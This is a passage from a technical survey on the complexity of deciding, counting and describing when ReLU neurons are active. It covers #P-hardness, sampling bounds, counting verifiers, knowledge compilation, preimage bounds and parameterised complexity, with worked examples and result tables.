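The active set of the neuron v built earlier from a 3SAT formula has one small simplex for each satisfying assignment, and each simplex has volume (1/8)^n / n! for n variables. In the two-variable example this is 1/128, so with two satisfying assignments the active volume is 1/64. Dividing the active volume by the volume of one simplex gives the number of satisfying assignments. Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the satisfying assignments of a 3SAT formula is #P-complete, so computing the exact active volume is #P-hard for a neuron directly above one hidden layer. If the inputs are restricted to bit strings, v is active exactly on the satisfying assignments, so counting its active inputs is also hard.

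An activating input is easy to find for some of these neurons. If each clause has only two literals and no literal is negated, setting every variable to true satisfies the formula, so v is active at the corner where all inputs are 1. Valiant showed that counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas is still #P-complete. The formula "(x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3)" has five satisfying assignments, four with x2 true and one with x2 false, so the active volume is 5 · (1/8)^3 / 6, or about 0.0016.

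### Sampling and the two kinds of error

The simplest estimate is to draw inputs at random, run the network on each, and record the fraction that activate the component. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent samples, says how many draws are enough. For an additive error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it takes

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. An error of at most 0.01 with 99% confidence takes 26,492. Neither the number of inputs nor the size of the network appears in the formula, so this costs 26,492 forward passes for any network. It also works for any distribution that one can sample from independently, such as a large collection of natural text, although the estimate then applies only to that distribution.

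An additive error of 0.01 is small enough to be useful for a component that is active on 30% of the domain, but too large to tell us much about one that is active very rarely. If none of the 26,492 samples activates the component, we can be 95% confident that it is active on fewer than about 1 in 8,800 inputs. If the domain is all bit strings of length 100, more than 10^26 inputs could still activate it.

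To get a small relative error from sampling, one needs enough samples to see many active inputs, so the number of samples grows as the active set shrinks. If the component is active on a fraction p of the domain, a standard bound for relative error ε with confidence 1 − δ is 3·ln(2/δ)/(ε²p) samples. For 10% error with 99% confidence, this is about 1.6 million samples when p is one in a thousand. If exactly one bit string of length 50 activates the component, a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 3.4 × 10^15 samples, which would take more than a century at a million forward passes per second.

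A cleverer algorithm can't avoid this problem in general, because an estimate that is always within, say, 50% of the true count is zero exactly when the true count is zero. Computing such an estimate therefore decides whether the component is ever active, which is NP-hard for a neuron above a hidden layer. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* that even a randomised polynomial-time method that occasionally fails to give such an estimate would imply NP = RP, meaning that randomised algorithms could solve every NP problem quickly. Most complexity theorists think this is about as unlikely as P = NP. The 2019 result is for binarised networks, in which every weight is 1 or −1 and neurons output the sign of their pre-activation. Barceló and colleagues reach the same conclusion for ReLU networks.

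Estimating a count can be hard even when the count is known not to be zero. Formulas with two literals per clause and no negations always have at least one satisfying assignment, but estimating how many they have to within a small relative error is impossible in polynomial time unless NP = RP.

### Counting with a verifier

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) study the counting version of verification, where the task is to count the inputs in a given set for which a network's output meets a given condition. In their work the condition describes a safety violation, but if the condition is that a neuron's pre-activation exceeds zero, the task is to count the inputs that activate that neuron. They call the fraction of allowed inputs that meet the condition the violation rate. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same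 definition for networks trained by reinforcement learning.

Counting points only makes sense on a finite domain, since a box of real inputs usually contains either no violating inputs or infinitely many. Marzari and colleagues therefore assume a grid, and argue that this loses nothing in practice because computers store numbers with finitely many digits. They state that the counting problem is #P-complete. To prove this, they reuse the 3SAT reduction of Katz and colleagues and claim that satisfying assignments correspond one-to-one to violating inputs.

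Despite the flaw in that reduction, the claim holds for inputs restricted to 0 and 1. Marzari and colleagues use only the parts of the network that compute "not", "or" and "and", and Sälzer and Lange confirm that these parts work on bit strings. The claim does not depend on the faulty gadget, which was meant to exclude values between 0 and 1.

However, Marzari and colleagues add that one can relax the restriction by using a finer grid, and this doesn't follow. For example, the single clause "x1 or x2 or x3" has seven satisfying assignments. On the grid with values 0, 1/2 and 1, the network reaches its target output whenever the three inputs add up to at least 1, which happens at 23 of the 27 points, so these points no longer match the satisfying assignments one-to-one. The theorem still holds on bit strings, and Sälzer and Lange's own network with one hidden layer would easily extend it to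 finer grids, because its output reaches the target only at corners that satisfy the formula, whatever other points the grid contains.

Their exact counting algorithm works with any verifier that always returns a correct answer. It first uses the verifier to check whether any input in the whole box violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. If either check finds no such input, the box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and all its points can be counted at once. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half. In a worked example with two inputs and a grid spacing of 0.01, it finds 8,951 violating points out of 10,201, a rate of 87.7%. On the same grid, the small network's neuron that is active where |x1 − x2| > 1/2 has 2,550 active points, or 24.998%, very close to the active region's true area of 1/4.

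Most of the computation is spent on the boundary between the two kinds of input. Boxes that straddle it have to be cut repeatedly, down to the grid spacing if the boundary is slanted. If each input can take 101 values, a boundary passes through roughly a hundred grid cells with two inputs and a hundred million with five. In the experiments, the exact counter took three to four hours on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With five inputs, it didn't finish within 24 hours.

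### CountingProVe

For larger problems, Marzari and colleagues propose a randomised method called CountingProVe. It follows a single path down the tree of boxes instead of exploring every branch:

1. Sample points in the current box, and cut the box so that about half of the violating samples lie on each side.
2. Keep one side, chosen by a coin flip, and discard the other.
3. After s cuts, count the violations in the remaining small box exactly and multiply by 2^s.
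4. Shrink the result slightly, by a factor 2^β, as a safety margin.
5. Repeat the whole procedure t times and keep the smallest result.

Each violating point survives s coin flips with probability 1/2^s, so the result of step 3 is correct on average, however badly the cuts divide the violations. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, a single run overestimates the true rate with probability at most 2^−β after the shrinking. The smallest of t independent results is too high only if all of them are, which has probability at most 2^−βt. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2^−7, or about 0.8%. The method therefore gives a lower bound on the violation rate with over 99% confidence. Running it on the opposite condition gives an upper bound. (Marzari and colleagues claim the same confidence for the two bounds together, but each can fail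 separately, so the guarantee for the interval is about 98.4%.)

The table shows some of their results. The last two networks belong to ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. The property requires that the advice "clear of conflict" never get the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

| Network | Inputs | Exact counter | CountingProVe interval | CountingProVe time |
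|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 2 | 55.22% after 196 minutes | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 minutes |
| Random network | 5 | unfinished after 24 hours | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 minutes |
| Random network | 10 | unfinished after 24 hours | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 minutes |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | 5 | unfinished after 24 hours | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 minutes |
| ACAS Xu 3.3 | 5 | unfinished after 24 hours | 0% to 2.54% | 245 minutes |

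Across the 34 ACAS Xu networks that Marzari and colleagues tested on this property, the intervals were 2.83 percentage points wide on average and took about four hours each. This is much better than the exact counter, but plain sampling looks better still. By Hoeffding's inequality, 26,492 forward passes give an interval two points wide with 99% confidence. Marzari and colleagues set the number of samples for placing the cuts at 3 million, and the same number of plain samples would give an interval less than 0.2 points wide.

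CountingProVe also has trouble when the true count is zero, the case that matters most for a claim like "never active". On another ACAS Xu property, which holds for every network, it returned intervals that started at 0% and ended between 2.26% and 2.88% for the five networks reported. These intervals are correct, but they don't distinguish a property that always holds from one that fails on 2% of inputs. The last row of the table is similar. In a separate test, Marzari and colleagues ran an ordinary verifier on ACAS Xu 3.3, and it proved in 74 seconds that this network never violates the property. This proof took less time than the approximate count and was more informative.

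### Relative error with the help of an NP solver

Approximating the count to within a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard, but not much harder than that. Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s that a randomised algorithm can approximate any #P count to within a small relative error in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems. Exact counting appears to be far harder, because Toda later proved that an algorithm with access to exact counts could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time.

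Such algorithms cut the active set down at random until it is small enough to list. When the inputs are bit strings, the algorithm picks a random subset of the bits and flips a coin to decide whether the number of 1s among them must be even or odd. About half of the active inputs meet this requirement. With 1,000 active inputs and six such requirements, about 16 should remain. The solver finds these one by one, and if there are 15, the estimate is 15 · 64 = 960. Repeating the process several times makes a large error unlikely.

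CountingProVe also halves the set repeatedly, but its cuts keep or discard whole blocks of neighbouring inputs. Active inputs that are close together tend to be kept or discarded together, so a single run can give a result far from the true count. With random parity requirements, whether one active input is kept is independent of whether any other given one is, even if the two differ in only one bit. The number kept therefore stays close to its average, and the estimate has a guaranteed bound on its error in both directions. However, the solver has to handle the parity requirements together with the network.

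Baluta and colleagues applied this to binarised networks. Their tool, NPAQ, translates a network and a property into a logical formula while preserving the count, then runs an existing approximate counter that relies on a solver for logical formulas. On 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, it finished 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each. Its running time didn't depend on the size of the true count, whereas the time needed to sample to a fixed relative error rises steeply as the count falls.

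An attacker can train an image classifier to give a chosen label whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. In one application, Baluta and colleagues estimated how often this attack succeeds over all possible inputs containing the trigger, and found that the rate can differ considerably from the success rate on test images.

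## Can the active inputs be written down in a short, usable description?

The active inputs of a ReLU neuron always form a finite number of flat-sided pieces, so they can be listed exactly, but the list can be exponentially long. A cleverer format helps in some cases, but unless a standard assumption of complexity theory is wrong, some neurons have no description that is both reasonably short and quick to query.

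### How many pieces an active set can have

The pieces are the activation regions in which the neuron is on. Each is a polyhedron, the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

A single layer can already produce a great many regions. Each first-layer neuron divides the input space along a hyperplane, which for two inputs is a line. One line makes two regions, and two crossing lines make four. A third line crosses the first two, which cut it into three segments, and each segment splits one existing region in two, for a total of seven. The same argument works in any dimension. If m hyperplanes are in general position, meaning that there are no coincidences such as parallel lines or three lines through one point, they divide d-dimensional space into

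C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + ... + C(m, d)

regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. For 100 first-layer neurons this gives the following numbers.

| Input dimension | Regions from 100 neurons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
| 10 | about 1.9 × 10^13 |
| 100 or more | 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30 |

With 100 or more input variables, every possible activation pattern of the layer can occur if the inputs can take any real values. Restricting the inputs to a box may exclude some of the regions, and trained networks seem to have fewer, but later layers can divide each region further. With only two or three input variables, listing the regions is practical.

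An active set can have a short description even when every list of its convex pieces is long. For example, dropping the clauses from the neuron v built earlier from a 3SAT formula leaves the pre-activation 1/2 − 4·Σ p_i, where p_i is the distance from x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1. This neuron is active close to every corner of the box and nowhere else. The midpoint between any two corners has at least one coordinate equal to 1/2, which makes the neuron inactive there, so no convex piece of the active set contains both corners. With 20 inputs and 40 hidden neurons, any list of convex pieces therefore has at least 2^20 entries, or about a million. Yet the single inequality Σ p_i < 1/8 describes the whole set.

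### Counting the regions

It helps to know how many regions there are before trying to list them. Stargalla and colleagues found that researchers use at least six definitions of a region, and that these give different counts. Suppose the small network from earlier outputs the value of its neuron v, which is max(0, |x1 − x2| − 1/2). The network has five activation regions but only four proper activation regions, which must have full dimension, because one of the five is just the diagonal line. The other four definitions depend on the function the network computes, not on the activation patterns. The output is zero on the whole band around the diagonal, so the band is a single region under these definitions, and the two triangles bring the total to three.

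The four function-based definitions differ in whether a region must be convex, whether it must be connected, and whether it includes its boundary. Stargalla and colleagues give a six-neuron example with seven activation regions, five proper activation regions, four convex regions, and three regions under each of the other definitions. A list of active pieces may have fewer entries than any of these counts, because it can merge neighbouring regions where the neuron is active with different slopes. For a neuron that is active everywhere, one piece is enough.

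Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for one hidden layer. The proof turns a graph into a network with an input for each node and a neuron for each edge. The neuron for the edge between nodes i and j has pre-activation x_i − x_j. The activation pattern then puts an arrow on every edge, from the larger value to the smaller, so the arrows can never form a loop. For a triangle, the three neurons compute x1 − x2, x2 − x3 and x1 − x3. Only six of the eight patterns occur because, for example, x1 > x2 and x2 > x3 rule out x1 ≤ x3. Linial showed that counting the loop-free ways to put arrows on a general graph is #P-complete, so counting regions is at least as hard.

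With one hidden layer, it is easy to tell whether there is more than one region. For the four function-based definitions, an algorithm groups the neurons that share a hyperplane and checks whether the kinks they cause cancel out. With two hidden layers, the problem becomes NP-complete under those definitions. Stargalla and colleagues prove this with a construction much like v, followed by a ReLU. If the formula is satisfiable, the output is positive somewhere and there are at least two regions; otherwise, the output is zero everywhere and there is only one.

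The same construction shows how hard it is to check a smaller network proposed as a description of a larger one. Deciding whether the two networks compute the same function takes polynomial time if both have one hidden layer, but is coNP-complete for any larger fixed number of hidden layers.

Approximating the count is also hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. For three or more hidden layers and n inputs, Stargalla and colleagues build networks that have one region if a formula is unsatisfiable and at least 2^n + 1 if it is satisfiable. A polynomial-time method that never overestimated the count, or underestimated it by more than a factor of 2^n, would therefore decide satisfiability. For 100 inputs, that factor is about 10^30. With two hidden layers, the factor they can rule out is smaller but still nearly exponential. Both results concern the function-based definitions. With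 one hidden layer, nobody knows whether a good approximation is possible.

An algorithm can count activation regions without storing a list of them. It goes through all 2^s patterns of s neurons one at a time, tests each with linear programs, and keeps only a running total. This takes exponential time but only polynomial memory. Stargalla and colleagues show that polynomial memory is also enough for two of the other definitions of a region. For convex regions, they leave open whether any finite algorithm exists.

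### What makes a description useful

The network's weights describe every active set exactly and fairly briefly, but they don't make it easy to tell whether the neuron is active anywhere in a given sub-box, whether it is active on the whole sub-box, or how many inputs activate it.

How useful a description is depends on the question one wants to answer. For a first-layer neuron, one can tell from the weights whether a sub-box contains any active input by checking only the point where the pre-activation is largest. The weights are little help in counting the active inputs.

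Knowledge compilation is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies this trade-off for logical formulas. It involves translating a formula once into a form that makes many later queries fast, though the translation itself may take a lot of computation. When inputs are bit strings, an active set is exactly the set of assignments that make some formula true, so the theory applies directly. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares more than a dozen such forms by how compact they are and which queries and operations they make fast. *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) still calls this map the standard reference.

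One familiar form is disjunctive normal form (DNF), a list of terms joined by "or", where each term fixes the values of some of the bits. Each term describes a sub-box, so DNF is the bit-string counterpart of a list of polyhedra. To check whether the active set overlaps a given sub-box, one looks through the list for a term that doesn't contradict it. Counting the active inputs is harder because the terms can overlap.

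A DNF can be very long even when the rule behind it is simple. For example, a neuron that is active when an odd number of its n input bits are 1 can be built with n hidden neurons. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so every term must include every bit, and for 20 bits the DNF needs 524,288 terms. An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), which is a flowchart that branches on the bits in a fixed order, is much shorter for this neuron. It needs at most two nodes per bit, one for an odd number of 1s so far and one for an even number.

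An even more compact form, called d-DNNF, combines smaller formulas with "and" and "or" under two restrictions. Parts joined by "and" share no variables, and parts joined by "or" are never true together. One can then count the satisfying assignments by multiplying at every "and" and adding at every "or", with a small correction for variables that a part doesn't mention. Dropping the second restriction makes the form more compact, but counting is no longer fast.

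A usable description may still be hard for a person to understand. Darwiche and Marquis distinguish forms that people can read and write from forms that a computer can query quickly, and they say the most powerful of the queryable forms are unsuitable for people to interpret directly.

### A neuron that encodes every formula of a given size

Under a standard assumption, no form of representation is both compact and quick to query for every formula. Darwiche and Marquis call this a classical result and credit it to Selman and Kautz and to Cadoli and Donini. Querying here means checking whether a formula guarantees that at least one of some given literals is true. For a neuron, this means checking whether it is inactive on the whole sub-box where those literals are all false.

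The argument is short when one spells it out for neurons on bit strings. Fix a number n of variables and list every possible clause of three literals on different variables. There are 8·C(n, 3) such clauses, or about 1.3 million for n = 100. Now define a neuron g that has one input for each variable and an extra input t_c, a switch, for each clause c. Its pre-activation is

1/2 − Σ ReLU(t_c − q1 − q2 − q3),

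where the sum runs over all the clauses and q1, q2 and q3 are the values of the literals in clause c. Each ReLU outputs 1 if its switch is on and its clause is false, and 0 otherwise. So g is active exactly when the variables satisfy every clause that is switched on.

To test whether a 3SAT formula with n variables is satisfiable, one turns on the switches for its clauses, turns off all the others, and checks whether g is active anywhere in the remaining sub-box. Every formula with n variables can therefore be tested on the same neuron by choosing the right sub-box. For n = 3, the neuron has 11 inputs, and its eight switches can select any of 256 sets of clauses.

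Suppose g always had a polynomial-length description from which a computer could answer such questions in polynomial time. Someone could work out this description once for each n, however long that took, and then use it to decide every formula with n variables in polynomial time. NP would then lie in P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve given a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the size of the instance. Karp and Lipton showed in 1980 that in this case the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

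Adding "the switch is off" as a fourth literal to each clause of the earlier construction for real inputs gives the same result on a box.

This result rules out more than NP-hardness does. Even if finding an activating input is NP-hard, years of study might still produce a convenient summary of an important neuron. If the assumption holds, no such summary exists for g at large n, so no amount of study could produce one. But the result concerns specially constructed neurons, and a particular trained neuron may well have a short and convenient description.

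### Finding the shortest description

Even when a short description exists, it can be hard to find. Suppose a neuron is active when "x1 and x2", "not x1 and x3" or "x2 and x3" holds. The last term is redundant, because when x2 and x3 are both 1, one of the first two terms is true whatever x1 is. Spotting such redundancies is manageable with three variables, but in general a shorter DNF may share no terms with the original.

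Umans (2001), in *The Minimum Equivalent DNF Problem and Shortest Implicants*, studied the problem of finding the shortest DNF equivalent to a given one. Deciding whether any DNF of at most a given length agrees with the original on every input was proved Σ2p-complete in 1998, according to *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization* (2008). The 2008 paper shows that the problem remains Σ2p-complete, under the looser Cook reductions, when formulas of any depth are allowed. Allowing deeper formulas may make the shortest description shorter, but finding that description is still hard.

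The hardness carries over to neurons above one hidden layer, because one can turn any DNF into such a neuron. A term with k literals becomes a hidden neuron that adds up the values of the literals, subtracts k − 1 and applies a ReLU. On bit strings it outputs 1 if the term is true and 0 otherwise. The neuron above adds up these outputs and subtracts 1/2, so it is active exactly when some term is true. A method for finding the shortest DNF description of a neuron's active set would therefore find the shortest DNF equivalent to any given DNF.

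Finding a description close to the shortest length is also hard. *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σ₂ᵖ minimization problems* (Dick and Umans, 2009) shows that, for several variants of DNF minimisation, it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to come within a factor of n^(1/3 − ε) of the shortest length, and for some within n^(1/2 − ε), for any small constant ε. If n is a million and ε is very small, these factors are just under 100 and 1,000.

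Finding a short description can be hard even when the active set is fully known. Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues study this case in *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, where the function's value on every input is already listed in a table. Deciding whether a DNF with at most k terms fits the table is still NP-complete, measured against the table's length. So a researcher who had run a component on its entire domain could still face a hard search for the shortest description.

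### Bounds from inside and outside

If an exact description is too long, one can look for two simpler sets, one inside the active set and one containing it. Kautz and Selman (1996) proposed this for logical formulas in *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation*, using lists of Horn clauses as the bounds. Horn clauses are essentially rules with a single conclusion, such as "if a and b, then c", and a computer can query a list of them in linear time. The neuron is certainly active somewhere in any sub-box that overlaps the inner set, and inactive throughout any sub-box that misses the outer set. For any other sub-box, one can either run a slow exact method or accept not knowing.

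Kautz and Selman tested a simplified version, in which each bound only fixes the values of some variables, on random formulas chosen to be difficult. These bounds settled between 66% and 88% of random queries with two or three literals. For formulas with 200 variables, a batch of 1,000 two-literal queries took 12,962 seconds with a standard solver alone and 55 seconds with the bounds. Computing the bounds took about 65 minutes.

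The tightest outer bound of this kind can be exponentially long, although new vocabulary sometimes shortens it. Kautz and Selman give an example in which rules determine who counts as a cognitive scientist from people's professions and the authors they read. With three professions, the tightest bound needs eight rules, and each further profession doubles the number. After adding terms such as "computer science buff", for anyone who is a computer scientist or reads a certain computer scientist, the number of rules grows only in proportion to the number of professions. But Kautz and Selman also prove that no choice of vocabulary or data structure always works, again unless NP lies in P/poly.

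### Computing the active set of a real network

For neural networks, the corresponding task is to compute a preimage, the set of all inputs whose outputs lie in a given set. If the output is a neuron's pre-activation and the given set is all positive numbers, the preimage is the neuron's active set.

Exact methods have worked on very small networks. In 2020, Matoba and Fleuret computed exact preimages for VCAS, a family of nine networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Each has a single hidden layer of 21 neurons. One of the four inputs was fixed, so the formula above gives at most 1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330 = 1,562 activation regions. The exact preimage of one piece of advice consisted of 131 polytopes (bounded polyhedra) on average. The exact method took an average of 6,352 seconds per network, or about an hour and three quarters, in tests reported in *On the Probabilistic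 Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025).

An inner bound takes much less computation. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) presents a method that covers part of the preimage with polytopes that provably lie inside it. On the same VCAS networks, the method needed 12 polytopes instead of 131. It took under 20 seconds per network and was on average 564 times faster than the exact method. A successor, *PREMAP* (2024), also computes outer bounds.

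Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, focus on outer bounds. Their method, INVPROP, picks a direction in input space and computes a guaranteed limit on how far the preimage can extend in that direction. Each limit gives a half-space that contains the whole preimage, and the intersection of many half-spaces is the outer bound. A loose limit only makes the bound larger, so the method can replace each ReLU with a simpler linear relaxation and still be correct. On a control problem called the double integrator, INVPROP produced sets over 2,500 times tighter than those of earlier work, and did so 2.5 times faster.

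A single intersection of half-spaces is always convex, which limits how closely it can fit the set of active inputs. In the small network, the two triangles where v is active have a total area of 1/4, but the smallest convex set that contains both is a hexagon of area 3/4. If the square is cut in half at x1 = 1/2, each half contains exactly one triangle, and a convex set can fit that triangle exactly. Kotha and colleagues allow for such cuts, but in high dimensions a good fit may require exponentially many cuts.

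Marzari and colleagues give up certainty instead. Their method, RF-ProVe, runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains a collection of shallow decision trees to predict which inputs lie in the preimage. Each branch of a tree ends in a box, and the method keeps boxes that contain only positive samples. It then draws new samples in any box that has too few. To conclude with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of a box lies in the preimage, it needs

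ln(0.001) / ln(0.995),

or about 1,379 samples, all of them positive. The table compares it with the exact method and PREMAP on VCAS and two control tasks, landing a simulated spacecraft (Lunarlander) and an aerospace task called Dubinsrejoin. "Coverage" is the share of the preimage that the pieces cover, and "error" is the share of the pieces that lies outside the preimage.

| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Error | Time |
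|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Lunarlander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| Lunarlander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Marzari and colleagues did not run the exact method on the control tasks because it can't handle networks of that size. On Dubinsrejoin, PREMAP missed its target of 90% coverage even with a thousand polytopes. An earlier sampling method that uses a single decision tree produced 4,929 boxes on the same task and reached 85% coverage.

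The guarantees behind these numbers differ. PREMAP proves that each polytope lies inside the preimage, but it estimates the coverage by sampling. RF-ProVe does not prove either containment or coverage. Its 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, so a few bad boxes may pass if it tests thousands of candidates. Fixing this would take little extra compute, since doubling the number of samples per box reduces each box's risk from one in a thousand to one in a million.

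The coverage guarantee is weaker. Marzari and colleagues prove a theorem about coverage, but at the precision they used, it requires more than 45 million training samples with three inputs, and over 30 times more for each additional input. With 20,000 samples, the evidence for good coverage comes from measurements rather than the theorem. Even when the measured coverage is 90% of an active set by volume, the pieces may miss a small, separate part of the set entirely.

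All of these networks are tiny by current standards. The tools of Kotha and colleagues have also helped verify properties of a network with 167,000 neurons, but those checks only test whether some input close to a given one changes the network's answer, and don't describe the whole preimage.

Box descriptions are also useful only when each input means something on its own. In a control task, a box might limit an aircraft's altitude and climb rate, and an engineer can read it as a rule. Marzari and colleagues leave out image classifiers partly because images lack this kind of structure. A box of pixel values gives a brightness range for each of thousands of pixels, so a person would learn little about what the component detects from even a short, exact list of such boxes.

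## Which kinds of network make the questions easier, and which make them harder?

Deciding whether a neuron is ever active is quick when only a few ReLU neurons lie below it. It is also feasible for shallow networks with two or three inputs, but the work grows steeply with the number of inputs and layers. Transformers that accept sequences of any length are harder still, and for some idealised versions no algorithm exists.

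### Good and bad exponents

NP-hardness relates running time to the total size of an instance. Parameterised complexity also relates it to one chosen number, the parameter k. For a neuron, k could be the number of ReLU neurons below it or the number of network inputs.

Suppose an instance has size N = 1,000 and k is 10. An algorithm that takes 2^k · N steps needs about a million, while one that takes N^k steps needs 10^30. Both are polynomial in N for any fixed k, but the exponent of N stays at 1 in the first and grows with k in the second. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm of the first kind, whose running time is some function of k times a fixed polynomial in N. Problems with algorithms of either kind belong to the larger class XP.

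Clique is the standard example of a problem in XP that is probably not fixed-parameter tractable. The problem is to decide whether a graph with N nodes contains k nodes that are all connected to each other. Trying every set of k nodes takes roughly N^k steps. Clique is complete for W[1], the first level of the W-hierarchy of complexity classes. A fixed-parameter algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would therefore yield one for Clique, and most complexity theorists think no such algorithm exists.

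The higher levels, W[2], W[3] and so on, probably contain harder problems. They involve deciding whether a logic circuit of bounded depth can output 1 when exactly k of its inputs are set to 1. At level t, no path through the circuit may pass through more than t gates with three or more inputs.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which earlier ruled out algorithms that run in time 2^o(s) for s ReLU neurons, also gives sharper bounds here. It implies that no algorithm solves Clique in time f(k) · N^o(k) for any function f. If the hypothesis holds, no algorithm can reduce the exponent of the brute-force search by more than a constant factor.

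### Networks for which the question is easy

One pass over a first-layer neuron's weights gives its largest possible pre-activation over a box or over all bit strings, which is enough to tell whether any of those inputs activates it.

Questions about deeper neurons are easier to answer if the network has few ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange note, as a corollary of their proof that reachability is in NP, that the problem takes polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons, s, is bounded. It is also fixed-parameter tractable in s, because solving one linear program for each of the 2^s on/off patterns takes 2^s times a polynomial. Twenty ReLU neurons require about a million linear programs. Neurons that are provably always on or always off on the domain don't count toward s, which is one reason the fast bounds of Zhong and colleagues are useful. If such bounds show that all but 15 neurons are always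 on or always off, at most 32,768 linear programs remain.

The questions are also easy for a network with few layers and few inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that works through the network one layer at a time. The first hidden layer divides the input space into regions along hyperplanes. Within each region, the pre-activations of the second hidden layer are affine, so they divide the region along hyperplanes again, and so on for later layers. A linear program then finds the largest pre-activation of the neuron in question on each final region.

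A layer of n neurons splits a region of d-dimensional space into at most about n^d pieces. Froese and colleagues count the output neuron as a layer, although it has no ReLU, so their ℓ-layer network has ℓ − 1 hidden layers. The whole procedure therefore takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, times a polynomial factor.

With two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, there are at most 500,501 regions, which a computer can easily go through. The aircraft-control networks of Katz and colleagues have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. One such layer can split a region into as many as 2,369,936 pieces, so six layers can produce at most about 1.8 × 10^38 regions. This bound is far below the 2 × 10^90 conceivable activation patterns, but a computer still couldn't go through that many regions.

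A researcher can reduce the input dimension d by restricting the domain, for example to the plane through three chosen inputs. Two coordinates specify each input in that plane, so the network behaves like one with d = 2. The answer then covers only inputs in the plane.

### Convex networks

If no weight after the first layer is negative, the pre-activation of every neuron is a convex function of the input. A linear program can then find the minimum of a neuron's pre-activation over a box, so it is easy to tell whether the neuron is ever inactive. Froese and colleagues mention these input-convex networks as an architecture that might avoid some of the hardness.

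Convexity does not make it easy to tell whether the neuron is ever active. Take a graph, give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each node, and consider a neuron with pre-activation

Σ |x_i − x_j| − c + 1/2,

where the sum runs over the edges of the graph and c is a whole number. Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, so every weight after the first layer is positive. A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, where the inputs are bits that divide the nodes into two groups. The sum then counts the edges between the groups. The neuron is therefore active somewhere exactly when some division separates at least c edges, and deciding this is the NP-hard problem Max-Cut.

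### Small neurons as decision diagrams

On bit strings, some neurons allow quick counting as well as quick decisions. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) considers networks whose inputs are bits and whose neurons output 1 if their pre-activation is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Each neuron computes a logical rule about bits, which the paper converts into an OBDD, the flowchart with a fixed order of bits described earlier.

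One example is a neuron with inputs A, B and C, weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05, and bias −0.52. If C is 0, the neuron activates when at least one of A and B is 1. If C is 1, both A and B must be 1. A flowchart with a few nodes can represent this rule, and it shows that four of the eight possible inputs activate the neuron.

For a neuron with n inputs and arbitrary weights, the flowchart has at most about 2^(n/2) nodes. If the weights and the threshold are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to W, the flowchart has at most about nW nodes. This is because, as in the table method for counting knapsack solutions, only the running total matters after some of the bits have been read, and there are few possible totals. For 100 inputs and W = 2,000, nW is 200,000, whereas 2^(n/2) is about 10^15. Scaling and rounding can turn real weights into whole numbers, but rounding may change the neuron's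 state on inputs close to the threshold. According to Shi and colleagues, the whole-number method made it possible to compile networks with hundreds of inputs, up from dozens in earlier work.

Once the flowchart exists, a single pass through it shows whether the neuron is ever active or counts the inputs that activate it. Another quick computation finds the fewest bit flips to a given input that would change the neuron's state.

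These advantages do not automatically extend to a whole network. Connecting the flowcharts of its neurons gives a logic circuit for the network, but queries on such a circuit are not generally quick. Shi and colleagues compile the circuit, gate by gate, into a sentential decision diagram, a restricted kind of d-DNNF. One can join two of these diagrams by "and" or "or" in polynomial time, but the result can be as large as the product of their sizes, so a long chain of joins may produce an exponentially large diagram. Shi and colleagues still obtained compact diagrams for networks trained on handwritten digits.

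### Few inputs are not enough

The reduction from 3SAT gives the network one input for every variable of the formula, so the hard instances it produces have many inputs. This reduction doesn't settle whether the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs d. Researchers posed that as an open problem at a conference on learning theory in 2025, and Froese and colleagues showed that the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable in d unless every problem in W[1] is fixed-parameter tractable.

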